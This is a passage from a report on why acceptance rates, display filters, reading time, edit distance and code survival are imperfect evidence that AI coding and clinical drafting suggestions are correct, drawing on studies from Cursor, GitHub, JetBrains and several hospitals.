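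Developers can also ask other people to rate the output without telling them where it came from. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, had six clinicians rate replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written each reply. Drafts from the medical records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5, and those from two systems that the researchers' institution managed averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the drafts from the institution's systems to need less editing.

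Blind raters have no earlier acceptance to defend, and they can't favour a reply because of its source. But they still read the reply before deciding what a good one would contain, so its content can anchor them as it would anchor the sender. Their ratings would be more independent if they wrote down the key advice before reading the reply, though this would take more expert time. Expert time is expensive, and an outside rater may not know the patient. Cao and colleagues didn't measure editing time or patient outcomes, and they say their results don't establish clinical safety.

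### When moving towards a suggestion is sensible

One could object that people ought to change their minds when they get good advice. If a pathologist and an AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, averaging their estimates typically reduces the error by about 29% compared with either one alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite equal weighting as a benchmark for rational use of advice, and their experts gave the AI slightly less weight than that. The experts' average error also fell when they had the AI's advice, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the AI doesn't seem to have made the group less accurate.

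Experiments can separate sensible updating from bias by controlling how informative the suggestion is. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel gave no information about the answer, so any movement towards its number was a mistake. AI suggestions usually carry some information, so researchers have to vary their quality or direction.

In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have given less weight to worse advice, as people who updated perfectly would, but they still moved towards figures that made their answers worse. The comparison exaggerates how well they told good advice from bad, because when the AI is closer to the truth, a fresh unaided estimate will also tend to be closer to the AI's figure.

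Random assignment to opposing suggestions avoids that problem, because a difference between the groups can't come from one side having had better reasons to begin with. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose personality traits for male and female characters, first alone and then with AI suggestions that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or did neither. People's choices became more stereotypical with suggestions that reinforced stereotypes and less stereotypical with suggestions that challenged them. The social media experiment also assigned people to different assistants at random. Participants might still have been reasonable to learn from a new argument, but to weigh a one-sided source sensibly they had to notice that it was one-sided, and most participants didn't notice this.

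Even sensible updating makes an acceptance log harder to interpret. Suppose a pathologist would have said 30%, sees the AI's 50% and reasonably settles on 40%. This halves the gap between their answers from 20 points to 10, and it would have done so whether the AI was right or wrong. The smaller gap makes the AI look more accurate than the pathologist's own view of the slide implied. To use that view as evidence about the AI, an analyst needs the original 30%, which ordinary acceptance logs don't contain.

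## What is hidden when only selected suggestions are shown

An acceptance log contains reactions only to suggestions that reached the screen. Many assistants use a display filter, a rule or model that holds a suggestion back, or stops it from being written, when the user seems unlikely to accept it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports that in JetBrains' editors, only 31% of requests to the AI model led to a suggestion on the screen, and users accepted 31% of those. About 10 in every 100 requests therefore ended in an acceptance, and in 69 the user had no suggestion to react to.

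A filter can raise the acceptance rate without improving any of the suggestions, as JetBrains' tests showed. It can also make each acceptance weaker evidence of correctness, because the mistakes it removes tend to be ones users would have caught.

### How Cursor's model learns to show nothing

Jain explains Cursor's approach with a simple reward, meaning a number that training pushes the model to increase. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

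0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. It is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance, so the model does better by not showing the second. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise the threshold to 40%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

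Copilot used a separate filter to avoid showing unpromising suggestions. In 2022, Parth Thakkar examined Copilot's software and found that it calculated a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jain's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to avoid unpromising suggestions.

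Correctness affects this reward only through acceptance. On average, a wrong suggestion that users accept 70% of the time earns 0.45, while a correct one that uses an unfamiliar function and is accepted only 15% of the time loses 0.10.

Jain reports that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). GitHub published similar figures in 2025 for Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code. It A/B tested each release against the version then in use. The last column assumes that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

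| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

If a perfect filter had removed 21% of the old Tab model's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 27% (1 / 0.79 − 1). Showing fewer suggestions could therefore account for nearly all of the 28% increase Cursor reported. Real filters also discard some suggestions that users would have accepted, so the new model probably wrote somewhat better suggestions too. Users may also have paid more attention to each suggestion when they saw fewer. The two published percentages aren't enough to determine how much each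 of these contributed.

GitHub's April release is easier to interpret because developers saw more suggestions and also accepted a larger share of them. A stricter filter alone can't explain both changes, since it would show fewer suggestions. The result is good evidence that developers liked the new suggestions better, but it would take a separate test to find out whether the suggestions were also correct more often.

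### Predicting acceptance from Copilot's logs

Jain's 25% is an example, and a developer could pick another number. Mozannar and colleagues derived a threshold from their model of the programmer's time, in which every suggestion takes time to check but an accepted one replaces writing with editing. Showing a suggestion saves time only if the chance of acceptance is above:

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

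Suppose checking a suggestion takes five seconds, editing it takes 10, writing the code by hand takes 30, and the suggestion appears without delay. The threshold is 5 / (30 − 10), or 25%. If checking takes 10 seconds, the threshold rises to 50%, so ideally each suggestion would have its own threshold.

The researchers couldn't calculate these thresholds because they couldn't predict checking time accurately. Their best model explained only 13% of its variation, little better than guessing the median every time. They settled for predicting each suggestion's chance of being accepted and hiding the suggestion if that chance was too low.

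Their filter works in two stages. The first looks at the existing code and the programmer's recent actions before Copilot has written anything. If the programmer has rejected the last 30 suggestions, for example, the filter can skip generating the next one. When the first stage is too uncertain, Copilot writes a suggestion and a second model takes its content into account as well.

The researchers trained and tested these models on the logs of the 535 Microsoft programmers described earlier. For programmers whose data it hadn't trained on, the second model predicted the response correctly 81.1% of the time. This is only slightly better than always predicting rejection, which would have been right a little under 80% of the time. But given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model ranked the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Adding the programmer's identity raised this to 79.5%,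 and then removing all information about the suggestion lowered it to 63%. So the content of the suggestion helped to predict what programmers did with it.

Much of the information the model lacked was probably about the programmer's state of mind, since labels for it had greatly improved the predictions in the group's earlier study. Ordinary logs don't include such labels, so a filter trained on them can't distinguish a programmer who is ignoring suggestions to concentrate from one who dislikes the suggestions.

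### Recounting the gain

Mozannar and colleagues then applied the filter retrospectively to the logged suggestions. A cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of them, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A stricter setting would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. The researchers estimated that the stricter setting would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expected this to be an overestimate.

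Counting the suggestions directly gives a smaller gain in acceptance rate than the published formula does. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The stricter filter hides 529 suggestions, including 46 (8.7%) that programmers accepted. That leaves 179 acceptances among 471 suggestions, a rate of 38.0%. The published formula subtracts 4.6% of the 225 acceptances, or about 10, when it should subtract 4.6% of all 1,000 suggestions, or 46. The same error affects the estimate for the cautious setting.

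| | Cautious setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions hidden | 25.3% | 52.9% |
| Acceptance rate without the filter | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Acceptance rate by the published formula | 29.7% | 45.6% |
| Acceptance rate by direct count | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Accepted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |

The stricter filter still produces a big rise, but it hides a fifth of the suggestions that programmers wanted. Some may be hidden only temporarily, since an assistant can offer the same code again a few keystrokes later. Some may also have been wrong, in which case hiding them helped. The logs contain no test results, so nobody can tell how many were wrong.

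The calculation also assumes that programmers would have treated the remaining suggestions in the same way, which *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* gives reason to doubt. JetBrains tested a model that blocked about 20% of requests before the AI generated anything, but the number of generations per user fell by only 13.8%. The researchers attribute the gap to users changing how they worked, which created more opportunities for completions. Mozannar and colleagues likewise say that a user study would be needed to show whether their filter makes programmers more productive.

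JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a similar filter in the company's products, a 2.5 MB model that runs on the user's computer and judges each suggestion in one or two milliseconds. Its inputs include typing speed, cursor position, and whether the suggestion refers to things that exist in the code. During training, explicit acceptances and cancellations counted for more than other reactions, and an acceptance counted for less if the user then edited or deleted the text. Checking whether the things referred to exist catches some real errors, and so does a rule in JetBrains' later tests that hides code that won't compile. A filter can therefore improve correctness directly, but only for errors that software can detect.

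According to this account, acceptance rose by about 50% and explicit cancellations fell by about 40%, while the share of code that came from completions stayed steady. The company's later tests found falls in that share that weren't statistically significant, but each comparison had only 157 to 278 users, too few to rule out a real loss.

### When the preferred suggestion is a fragment

A filter determines whether a suggestion is shown, but a tool's developer could also have the AI write several and show the one with the highest predicted acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour short suggestions. If a programmer needs seven lines, the first line is more likely to be right than all seven, so the tool can get more acceptances by offering the code one line at a time. Ziegler and colleagues imagined a tool that would raise its acceptance rate in much the same way,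 by halving every suggestion.

They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with known solutions, which had a median length of seven lines. The researchers cut each solution off after every token (a word or part of a word), from the first token to the complete solution. A model trained on Copilot acceptance data then scored all of these versions.

When the prompt contained only the problem description, the piece of the solution that the model scored highest could be any length, from a tiny fragment to the whole solution. When the prompt also included the first one, two or three lines of code, the highest-scoring piece came from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token.

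Every candidate in this experiment was the start of a correct solution, so the model was choosing code that would save a programmer almost no work, rather than code that was wrong. The effect may partly reflect the training data, since Copilot may have tended to show short suggestions. Also, no programmer saw the fragments. But GitHub came to a similar conclusion about Copilot.

### Removing the mistakes that users would have caught

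A display filter can make the suggestions users see more accurate, yet make acceptance a worse guide to which ones are correct. Suppose an assistant writes 100 suggestions. Sixty are correct, and users accept 80% of them. Twenty are plainly wrong, and users accept 5%. The other 20 are wrong but plausible, and users accept 70%. A developer then adds a filter that removes only the plainly wrong ones.

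| Invented figures | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 80 |
| Correct suggestions accepted | 48 | 48 |
| Plainly wrong suggestions accepted | 1 | 0 |
| Plausibly wrong suggestions accepted | 14 | 14 |
| Acceptance rate | 63% | 77.5% |
| Share of shown suggestions that are correct | 60% | 75% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that are correct | 76% | 77% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.1 | 1.1 |

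The filter spares users 20 bad suggestions, but the number of wrong suggestions they accept falls only from 15 to 14. Anyone who measures quality by the acceptance rate would see a gain of 14.5 percentage points, although the accuracy of accepted suggestions rises by only about one point.

The likelihood ratio falls because the mistakes that remain after filtering are hard to spot. Without the filter, users accept 80% of correct suggestions and 37.5% of wrong ones. With it, they accept 80% and 70%. An acceptance therefore raises the probability that a suggestion is correct from 60% to 76% without the filter, but only from 75% to 77% with it. The filter already captures most of the information that an acceptance would otherwise provide.

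Cursor's illustrative reward would produce this filter. Plainly wrong suggestions fall below the 25% threshold and would receive an average reward of -0.20. Plausible but wrong suggestions would average 0.45, not far below the 0.55 for correct ones.

A filter can also invalidate a correction that used to work. Suppose the company had audited the unfiltered assistant and found that users accepted 80% of correct suggestions and 37.5% of wrong ones. The subtract-and-divide formula from the section on corrections would correctly give an accuracy of (63 − 37.5) / (80 − 37.5), or 60%. Once the company adds the filter, the same formula gives (77.5 − 37.5) / (80 − 37.5), or 94%, although only 75% of the suggestions shown are correct. The formula fails because the filter changes the mix of mistakes, even though users' habits stay the same, so the company would need a new audit every time it changed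 the filter.

These figures are invented, and a filter won't necessarily weaken the evidence. A filter that caught plausible mistakes, for example by running the code against tests, would raise the ratio. But a filter trained on acceptance will tend to remove suggestions that users would reject and leave the errors they would miss.

### Selective labels

Researchers in other fields have long worked with outcomes that exist only when someone makes a particular decision. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome that a model is supposed to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses bail as an example. Researchers can find out whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge has released that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.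 *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points to a closely related problem in medicine called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to some patients, chosen because they seem likely to have it, a study of those patients can misjudge how accurate a diagnosis is.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether a model could improve its decisions. He could check the model's predictions against repayments when it would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but not when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made and had no repayment record.

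A developer who wants to replace one display filter with another has the same difficulty. Suppose the current filter shows 70 of every 100 suggestions and users accept 49 of them, or 70%. A proposed filter would keep 60 of those 70, including 45 that users accepted, and add 20 that the current filter hides. The new acceptance rate could be anywhere from 45/80 (56%), if users rejected all 20, to 65/80 (81%), if they accepted them all. The existing log contains no responses to those 20, so it can't narrow this range or show which filter users would prefer.

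The range can be even wider if one suggestion affects the reaction to the next. D'Amour explains that methods for these problems usually assume a decision about one case doesn't change another's outcome. Code completions often break that assumption, because accepting one suggestion changes the code in which the next one appears.

How well statistics can correct for missing data depends on why the data is missing. Data is "missing at random" if, once an analyst accounts for everything on record, the missing cases resemble the observed ones. It is "missing not at random" if something unrecorded affects both whether a case is observed and how it would have turned out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) classifies selective labels as missing not at random when human decision-makers rely on information that isn't in the data. For example, a loan officer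 may be swayed by an applicant's manner, which isn't recorded.

A developer can record everything a software filter uses to select suggestions, whereas a loan officer may rely on information that nobody records. But the user also influences which suggestions appear. Copilot offers a suggestion when the programmer pauses, and a programmer may pause because they are stuck or because they have gone to read the documentation. The log doesn't contain the reason for the pause, though that reason probably also affects whether they accept the suggestion. How people respond to suggestions during pauses may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond at other moments.

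De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, where outcomes are observed only for selected cases, even when every relevant factor is observed. For example, if a filter hides every suggestion that scores below 25%, the tool's developer knows exactly why those suggestions are missing but has no user reactions to them that propensity weighting could use.

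The gap can grow when developers retrain a filter on reactions to the suggestions it showed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would produce. In their example, which fits the lending case, every applicant would repay. A tenth of applicants belong to a smaller group, and the model can treat both groups alike or favour the smaller one. With complete data, it would treat them alike. But if it starts with even a slight preference for the smaller group, only that group gets loans. They are all repaid, so retraining strengthens the preference until it reaches its limit.

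The example is deliberately extreme, since this model has no way to favour the larger group, so it proves only that the failure can happen, not that it is common. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about cases without outcomes, within a range that the developer considers possible. In simulated lending, this performed nearly as well as training on everyone's outcomes. The method is useful only if the range is reasonably narrow, and a developer may have little basis for choosing a range for a kind of suggestion that nobody has seen.

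A lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but a developer can test whether a withheld code suggestion was correct, even though no user had the chance to accept it. To do so, the company has to keep the suggestion and the surrounding code, and customers may not want that. JetBrains explains that it doesn't store users' code and therefore can't analyse bad suggestions.

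### What showing less is good for

Developers can reasonably defend display filters on the grounds that even rejecting a wrong suggestion takes the user's attention. Jain argues that the model should show nothing when it lacks the information to predict the user's next action. If users had been accepting 30 of every 100 Tab suggestions and rejecting 70, then with the changes Jain reports, they would see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49. They would get the same amount of help with 30% fewer unwanted interruptions.

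GitHub also says too many suggestions can break a developer's focus. Its May release followed complaints that there were too many. The rate at which developers hid suggestions fell by 20% with that release and by a further 25.6% in November. In JetBrains' tests, explicit cancellations fell by 37% for Java, but the falls for Python and Kotlin weren't statistically significant.

How much an unwanted suggestion disrupts someone depends on what it contains. An unwanted word barely slowed people down in the typing experiment by Chitnis and colleagues, but a 10-line block of code takes much longer to read and may make a programmer lose their train of thought. A single threshold for showing suggestions will also suit some users badly, because some developers thought GitHub's tool offered suggestions too readily, while others asked for them immediately and continuously.

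Fewer interruptions could also help people check more carefully, because they have more attention left for each suggestion. But the checking calculation earlier in the report implies that users have less reason to check once the obvious mistakes are gone, because each check is less likely to find an error. None of these tests measured how many wrong suggestions users accepted before and after the filter, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

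The defence works well for a filter meant to avoid annoying people, but it doesn't justify treating the resulting acceptance rate as a measure of correctness. de Moor (2024) proposes a score that would at least discourage developers from pursuing acceptance alone. It combines a stand-in for the quality of completions with one for their timing, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. For example, parts of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Good timing therefore couldn't make up for poor completions, but whether the score reflected correctness would depend on the stand-in for quality.

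### Showing a small random sample

The most direct way to learn about withheld suggestions is to show a few of them. The software could show a random one in 20 despite the filter and record which ones they were. Because the selection is random, users' reactions to these suggestions are a fair guide to how they would have treated the rest.

In the invented example, the filter withholds 20 of every 100 suggestions, so showing one in 20 of those would add one suggestion per hundred. A tool used as much as Copilot was in GitHub's 2022 study could produce 200,000 suggestions in a couple of days, giving the developer reactions to about 2,000 that the filter would normally hide. If users accepted 5% of those, the estimate would be accurate to within about one percentage point, though repeated reactions from the same people would make it somewhat less precise. Counting each of these reactions 20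 times in the overall total would then recover the 63% acceptance rate expected without a filter.

To train a new filter for AI suggestions, JetBrains switches off its existing ones, which would otherwise bias the data. The company says this seriously harms the user experience, and that it therefore has much less data to train the filter that checks finished suggestions. Permanently leaving a random sample of suggestions unfiltered would spread the harm thinly over many users, but it would take longer to collect the same number of reactions.

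Cursor's training method includes some randomness, so the model sometimes takes actions that it currently rates as less likely, and Cursor collects new reactions within about two hours of releasing each version. But as the model learns to show nothing in a certain situation, suggestions there become rare, and so do the reactions that could reveal a mistake. The reward for showing nothing is 0 whether the missing suggestion would have been useless or excellent. To get reliable evidence, a developer would need to guarantee a minimum chance of showing a suggestion.

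Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that lets programmers see a suggestion even when the filter would hide it. This gives users back some control, and their requests could reveal where the filter is too strict. But the requests wouldn't be a random sample, because people would ask mainly when they were stuck or expected the assistant to do well.

Displaying suggestions at random shows whether users would accept the ones normally withheld, but not whether those suggestions are correct. Suppose five of the 20 withheld suggestions were correct but used an unfamiliar function, and users rejected them whenever they appeared. The filter would then seem right to hide all 20. To discover the mistake, the developer would have to test or audit random samples of both the withheld suggestions and those users normally see. The sample of normally shown suggestions would also reveal plausible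 errors that users accept.

Where mistakes are dangerous, testing and auditing may be the only acceptable part of this plan. A bad completion wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time, but a clinician might follow a wrong drug dose that the software would normally withhold. A hospital could send the withheld suggestions to experts who aren't treating the patient. That would show how many were correct without putting anyone at risk, but not how clinicians would have reacted to them at work.

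## Whether reading time, edit distance and later survival say more

Audits and random samples require money and expert time. Many developers already have cheaper records that might help them interpret an acceptance: how long the person looked at the suggestion, how much of it they changed, and how long it stayed in the finished work. Each record adds some information to the acceptance itself. But they all depend on someone noticing an error, so they add least for the errors that people already miss when they accept a suggestion.

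### Reading time

Dwell time is the time between a suggestion appearing and the person's next recorded action. It is most informative when it is very short. Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so one of the 169-word drafts that the radiation oncologists edited would take about 42 seconds to read. A doctor who sends it after five seconds can't have read it all, so an analyst can reasonably discount that acceptance.

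A long pause is harder to interpret. The doctor may be comparing the draft with the patient's record, struggling to understand it, or talking to someone at the door. Even a careful reader can miss the error, so in the earlier checking formula, dwell time is a clue to how often people check but not to how many errors they catch when they do.

In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin logged seven people's online searching for 14 weeks and asked them to rate the usefulness of the documents they viewed. They found no general relationship between how long someone displayed a document and how useful that person found it. Display times also differed significantly between people and between tasks. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a developer who uses reading time to judge AI suggestions would need a separate baseline for each user and each kind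 of task.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a more recent test, a trial of GPT-4 drafts at a Dutch hospital. It used the software's logs to measure the time between a doctor last opening a message and starting the reply. The screen showed the patient's message and the AI draft together. The median time was 53 seconds for doctors who went on to keep at least a tenth of the draft and 54 seconds for those who discarded nearly all of it.

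Draft length made no visible difference to reading time either. Among the drafts that doctors kept, the short ones had a median of 34 words and a median reading time of 56 seconds, and the long ones had medians of 100 words and 55 seconds. If doctors had spent most of that time reading the draft, the long ones should have taken longer. They may have spent it on the patient's message or record instead, but the log doesn't record how they divided their time.

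The researchers sorted drafts into kept and discarded using a word-overlap score. The 302 drafts they counted as discarded had a median of 1% on that score but 58% on a second overlap score. Some doctors may therefore have kept more of these drafts than the label suggests, which would weaken the comparison by making the two groups look more alike than they were.

The researchers also left out the 4% of messages where the doctor took more than 10 minutes to start replying, because such delays probably reflected interruptions. This is sensible for estimating a typical reading time, but it would also exclude a doctor who spent 12 minutes checking a dangerous draft against the patient's history.

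People who spend longer on a draft don't necessarily check it more carefully. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) logged professional translators as they corrected machine translations. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included who the translator was and which passage they were editing, but only 41% without that information. When other translators rated the results, the slower editors had not clearly improved the translations more than the faster ones. A change in one person's habits may be more informative than a difference between people. If someone who usually spends 40 seconds on a draft starts spending five, they have probably stopped reading it in full.

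### Counting edits

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the suggestion into the final text. An analyst can count them in characters or in words. Researchers in machine translation often use a version called the translation edit rate:

translation edit rate = number of word edits / number of words in the corrected text

The translation edit rate also counts moving a phrase as a single edit. If an editor moves a 10-word sentence to the end of a paragraph, that is one edit, while a plain count of word changes can include 10 deletions and 10 insertions.

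Neither version measures how much an edit matters. Suppose an assistant drafts a 100-word reply that tells a patient "You should not take the evening dose", when the patient does need it. The doctor deletes "not", a single edit, so the rate is 1/99, or about 1%. Another doctor receives a correct 100-word draft and replaces 40 words to make a paragraph friendlier, so the rate is 40%.

| Invented figures | Word edits | Edit rate |
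|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage instruction, doctor deletes "not" | 1 | 1% |
| Wrong dosage instruction, doctor misses it | 0 | 0% |
| Correct draft, doctor restyles a paragraph | 40 | 40% |

By this measure, the safe draft looks forty times worse than the dangerous one. Catching the dangerous error changes the score by only one percentage point, and if no one catches it, the draft gets a perfect score.

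Edit distance works better as a measure of effort, but an incomplete one. Researchers who study post-editing distinguish the time an edit takes, the keystrokes it needs and the thought behind it, which they try to infer from pauses. A doctor may need to open the patient's record before making an edit as small as deleting "not". In the Dutch trial, doctors who discarded nearly all of a draft spent a median of 100 seconds writing, compared with 74 for those who kept more. Their total times, including reading, were closer, at 171 and 153 seconds.

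How much effort people feel they spend can also differ from the number of edits. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of a study of patient messages, guesses that drafts start to help substantially when doctors edit less than 30% of the text. He thinks writing from scratch may be easier when they edit 75%. His team measured how much editing the drafts needed but has not yet studied how long doctors spend on it.

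### Errors that translators corrected and missed

In the main QE4PE experiment, researchers planted 13 serious errors in machine translations to see how professional translators would handle them. For example, they negated a statement, changed a number or corrupted an acronym. Twelve translators edited machine translations from English into Italian, and 12 edited translations from English into Dutch. The texts were medical abstracts and social media posts. Some translators saw plain text, and others saw text with possible errors highlighted.

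Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors than those without. Even if the translators with highlights corrected every error, those without must have missed about one in seven. They were experienced professionals whose whole task was to find mistakes, and they had the original English next to the translation. The errors they missed added nothing to the edit distance.

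The amount of editing also depended on things other than the quality of the text:

| Share of the text that translators changed | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 5% | 12% to 16% |
| English to Dutch | 14% | 9% to 11% |

Sarti and colleagues describe the machine translations as comparable in quality across the two languages, and the translations within each row were identical. Yet the first column alone would make the Italian translations look nearly three times as good as the Dutch ones, while the second would make them look worse. The researchers suggest that cultural factors may affect how readily people act on a highlight. With only three translators for each combination of language and display, personal habits could also explain part of the difference.

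Most of the translators said that the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Their results on the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help, so the translators, like the clinicians who labelled notes, seem to have misjudged their own work.

The experiment also gives some support to edit distance. Other professionals rated a sample of passages before and after editing, and they generally rated the edited versions higher. A professional's edit is therefore reasonable evidence that the original could be improved, but the lack of an edit is weaker evidence that the original was fine, because some translators were much more willing than others to leave a passage alone.

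### Which drafts clinicians edit

The largest body of evidence on how people edit AI drafts at work comes from medicine. Hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients, and "AI scribes" listen to appointments and draft clinical notes. Edit distance and message length are common measures in research on draft replies, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

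But edit distance can be measured only when someone uses the draft. In the Dutch trial, doctors could start with the draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 529 of 919 messages (58%) and kept at least a tenth of it in 227, about a quarter of all messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of their drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. An unused draft may therefore mean only that the message needed no reply.

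People's choices about when to use a draft are somewhat informative. One study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that these choices correlated strongly with quantitative metrics. But they also create a selection problem like the one with display filters. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use AI only for the sections of a note that they consider reliable. If they write the difficult sections themselves, the average edit distance can be low because the tool never drafted those sections.

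When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change medical content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at one Californian medical centre. The researchers grouped 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements into 713 passages and labelled what had changed in each. A passage could have several labels.

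| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

This is a point in favour of edit distance, because it suggests that clinicians' edits aren't mainly cosmetic. In one example, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives a usable twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug. But Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. A change to medical content may correct an error, add a detail that only a specialist would want, or introduce a mistake.

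The notes also contain real cases like the dosage example. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", a one-word edit that turns a settled cause into a suspected one. They also turned long paragraphs into bullet lists, which can take dozens of edits without changing any facts. According to the interviews in *Clinicians' rationale*, legal scrutiny, billing and the conventions of each specialty can also lead clinicians to edit a draft, even when it is correct.

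### Notes without errors, and notes without edits

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors. The software's vendor supplied the share of words changed for 960 notes, calculated much like a translation edit rate.

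Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. They found no errors in 68% of the drafts they rated. If the two samples are alike, physicians edited about 85 of every 100 notes but reported errors in only 32, so they edited at least 53 in which they found no errors. An edit is therefore weak evidence of an error, at least for the kinds of error in this survey.

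One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet the median note in their specialty had 34.4% of its words changed. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3%, although some of their drafts got less than half the maximum score. Ranking the specialties from least to most edited would therefore put the one with the best-rated drafts last. However, the ear, nose and throat figures come from only three doctors and 21 notes with edit data, and the rated notes weren't necessarily the same ones.

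Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily or not at all, because a change in either number could reveal a change in how carefully physicians review them. This is a good use of the measure, as long as someone investigates the change. A fall in editing is as ambiguous as a rise in acceptance, because physicians may have stopped reading the drafts.

### Why omissions escape editing

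Omissions were the most common error in the Davis pilot, affecting 18% of the rated drafts. Invented content affected 11.5%, and 9.3% contained things someone said that didn't belong in the note or that the AI attributed to the wrong person. These figures include only errors that physicians noticed in their own patients' notes, so they probably understate omissions.

The note-labelling and breast-screening studies showed that people easily overlook what an AI has left out. To spot an omission in a clinical note, a doctor has to remember the appointment well enough to compare the two, and AI scribes are attractive partly because they relieve doctors of that work.

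*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, cites estimates that these tools invent 1.47% of the sentences in a note and wrongly leave out 3.45% of the sentences in a transcript. About 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could cause major harm, which is about 6.5 serious inventions per 1,000 note sentences and 5.8 serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Because a transcript is usually longer than the note, a typical visit may well produce more serious omissions than serious inventions.

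In Dartmouth's account of the study of patient messages, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft was a bad reply even if nothing in it was false, and a physician who didn't think of pregnancy could have sent it with an edit distance of zero.

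Human review still removes many errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Edit distance would reflect the errors that reviewers corrected, but not those that remained. To find those, someone has to compare the final note with a recording of the appointment, because comparing it with the draft can't reveal anything that both leave out.

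### Code that stays in the project

Persistence, or survival, means that accepted material is still there after a set time. Its value as evidence depends on how long the analyst waits. After a few minutes, the programmer may have run the code and deleted it because it crashed. After a review, a second person has had the chance to object. After several months, customers may have run into a bug. In GitHub's 2022 study, survival over minutes correlated less closely than acceptance did with how productive developers felt, but survival over months of use is a tougher test.

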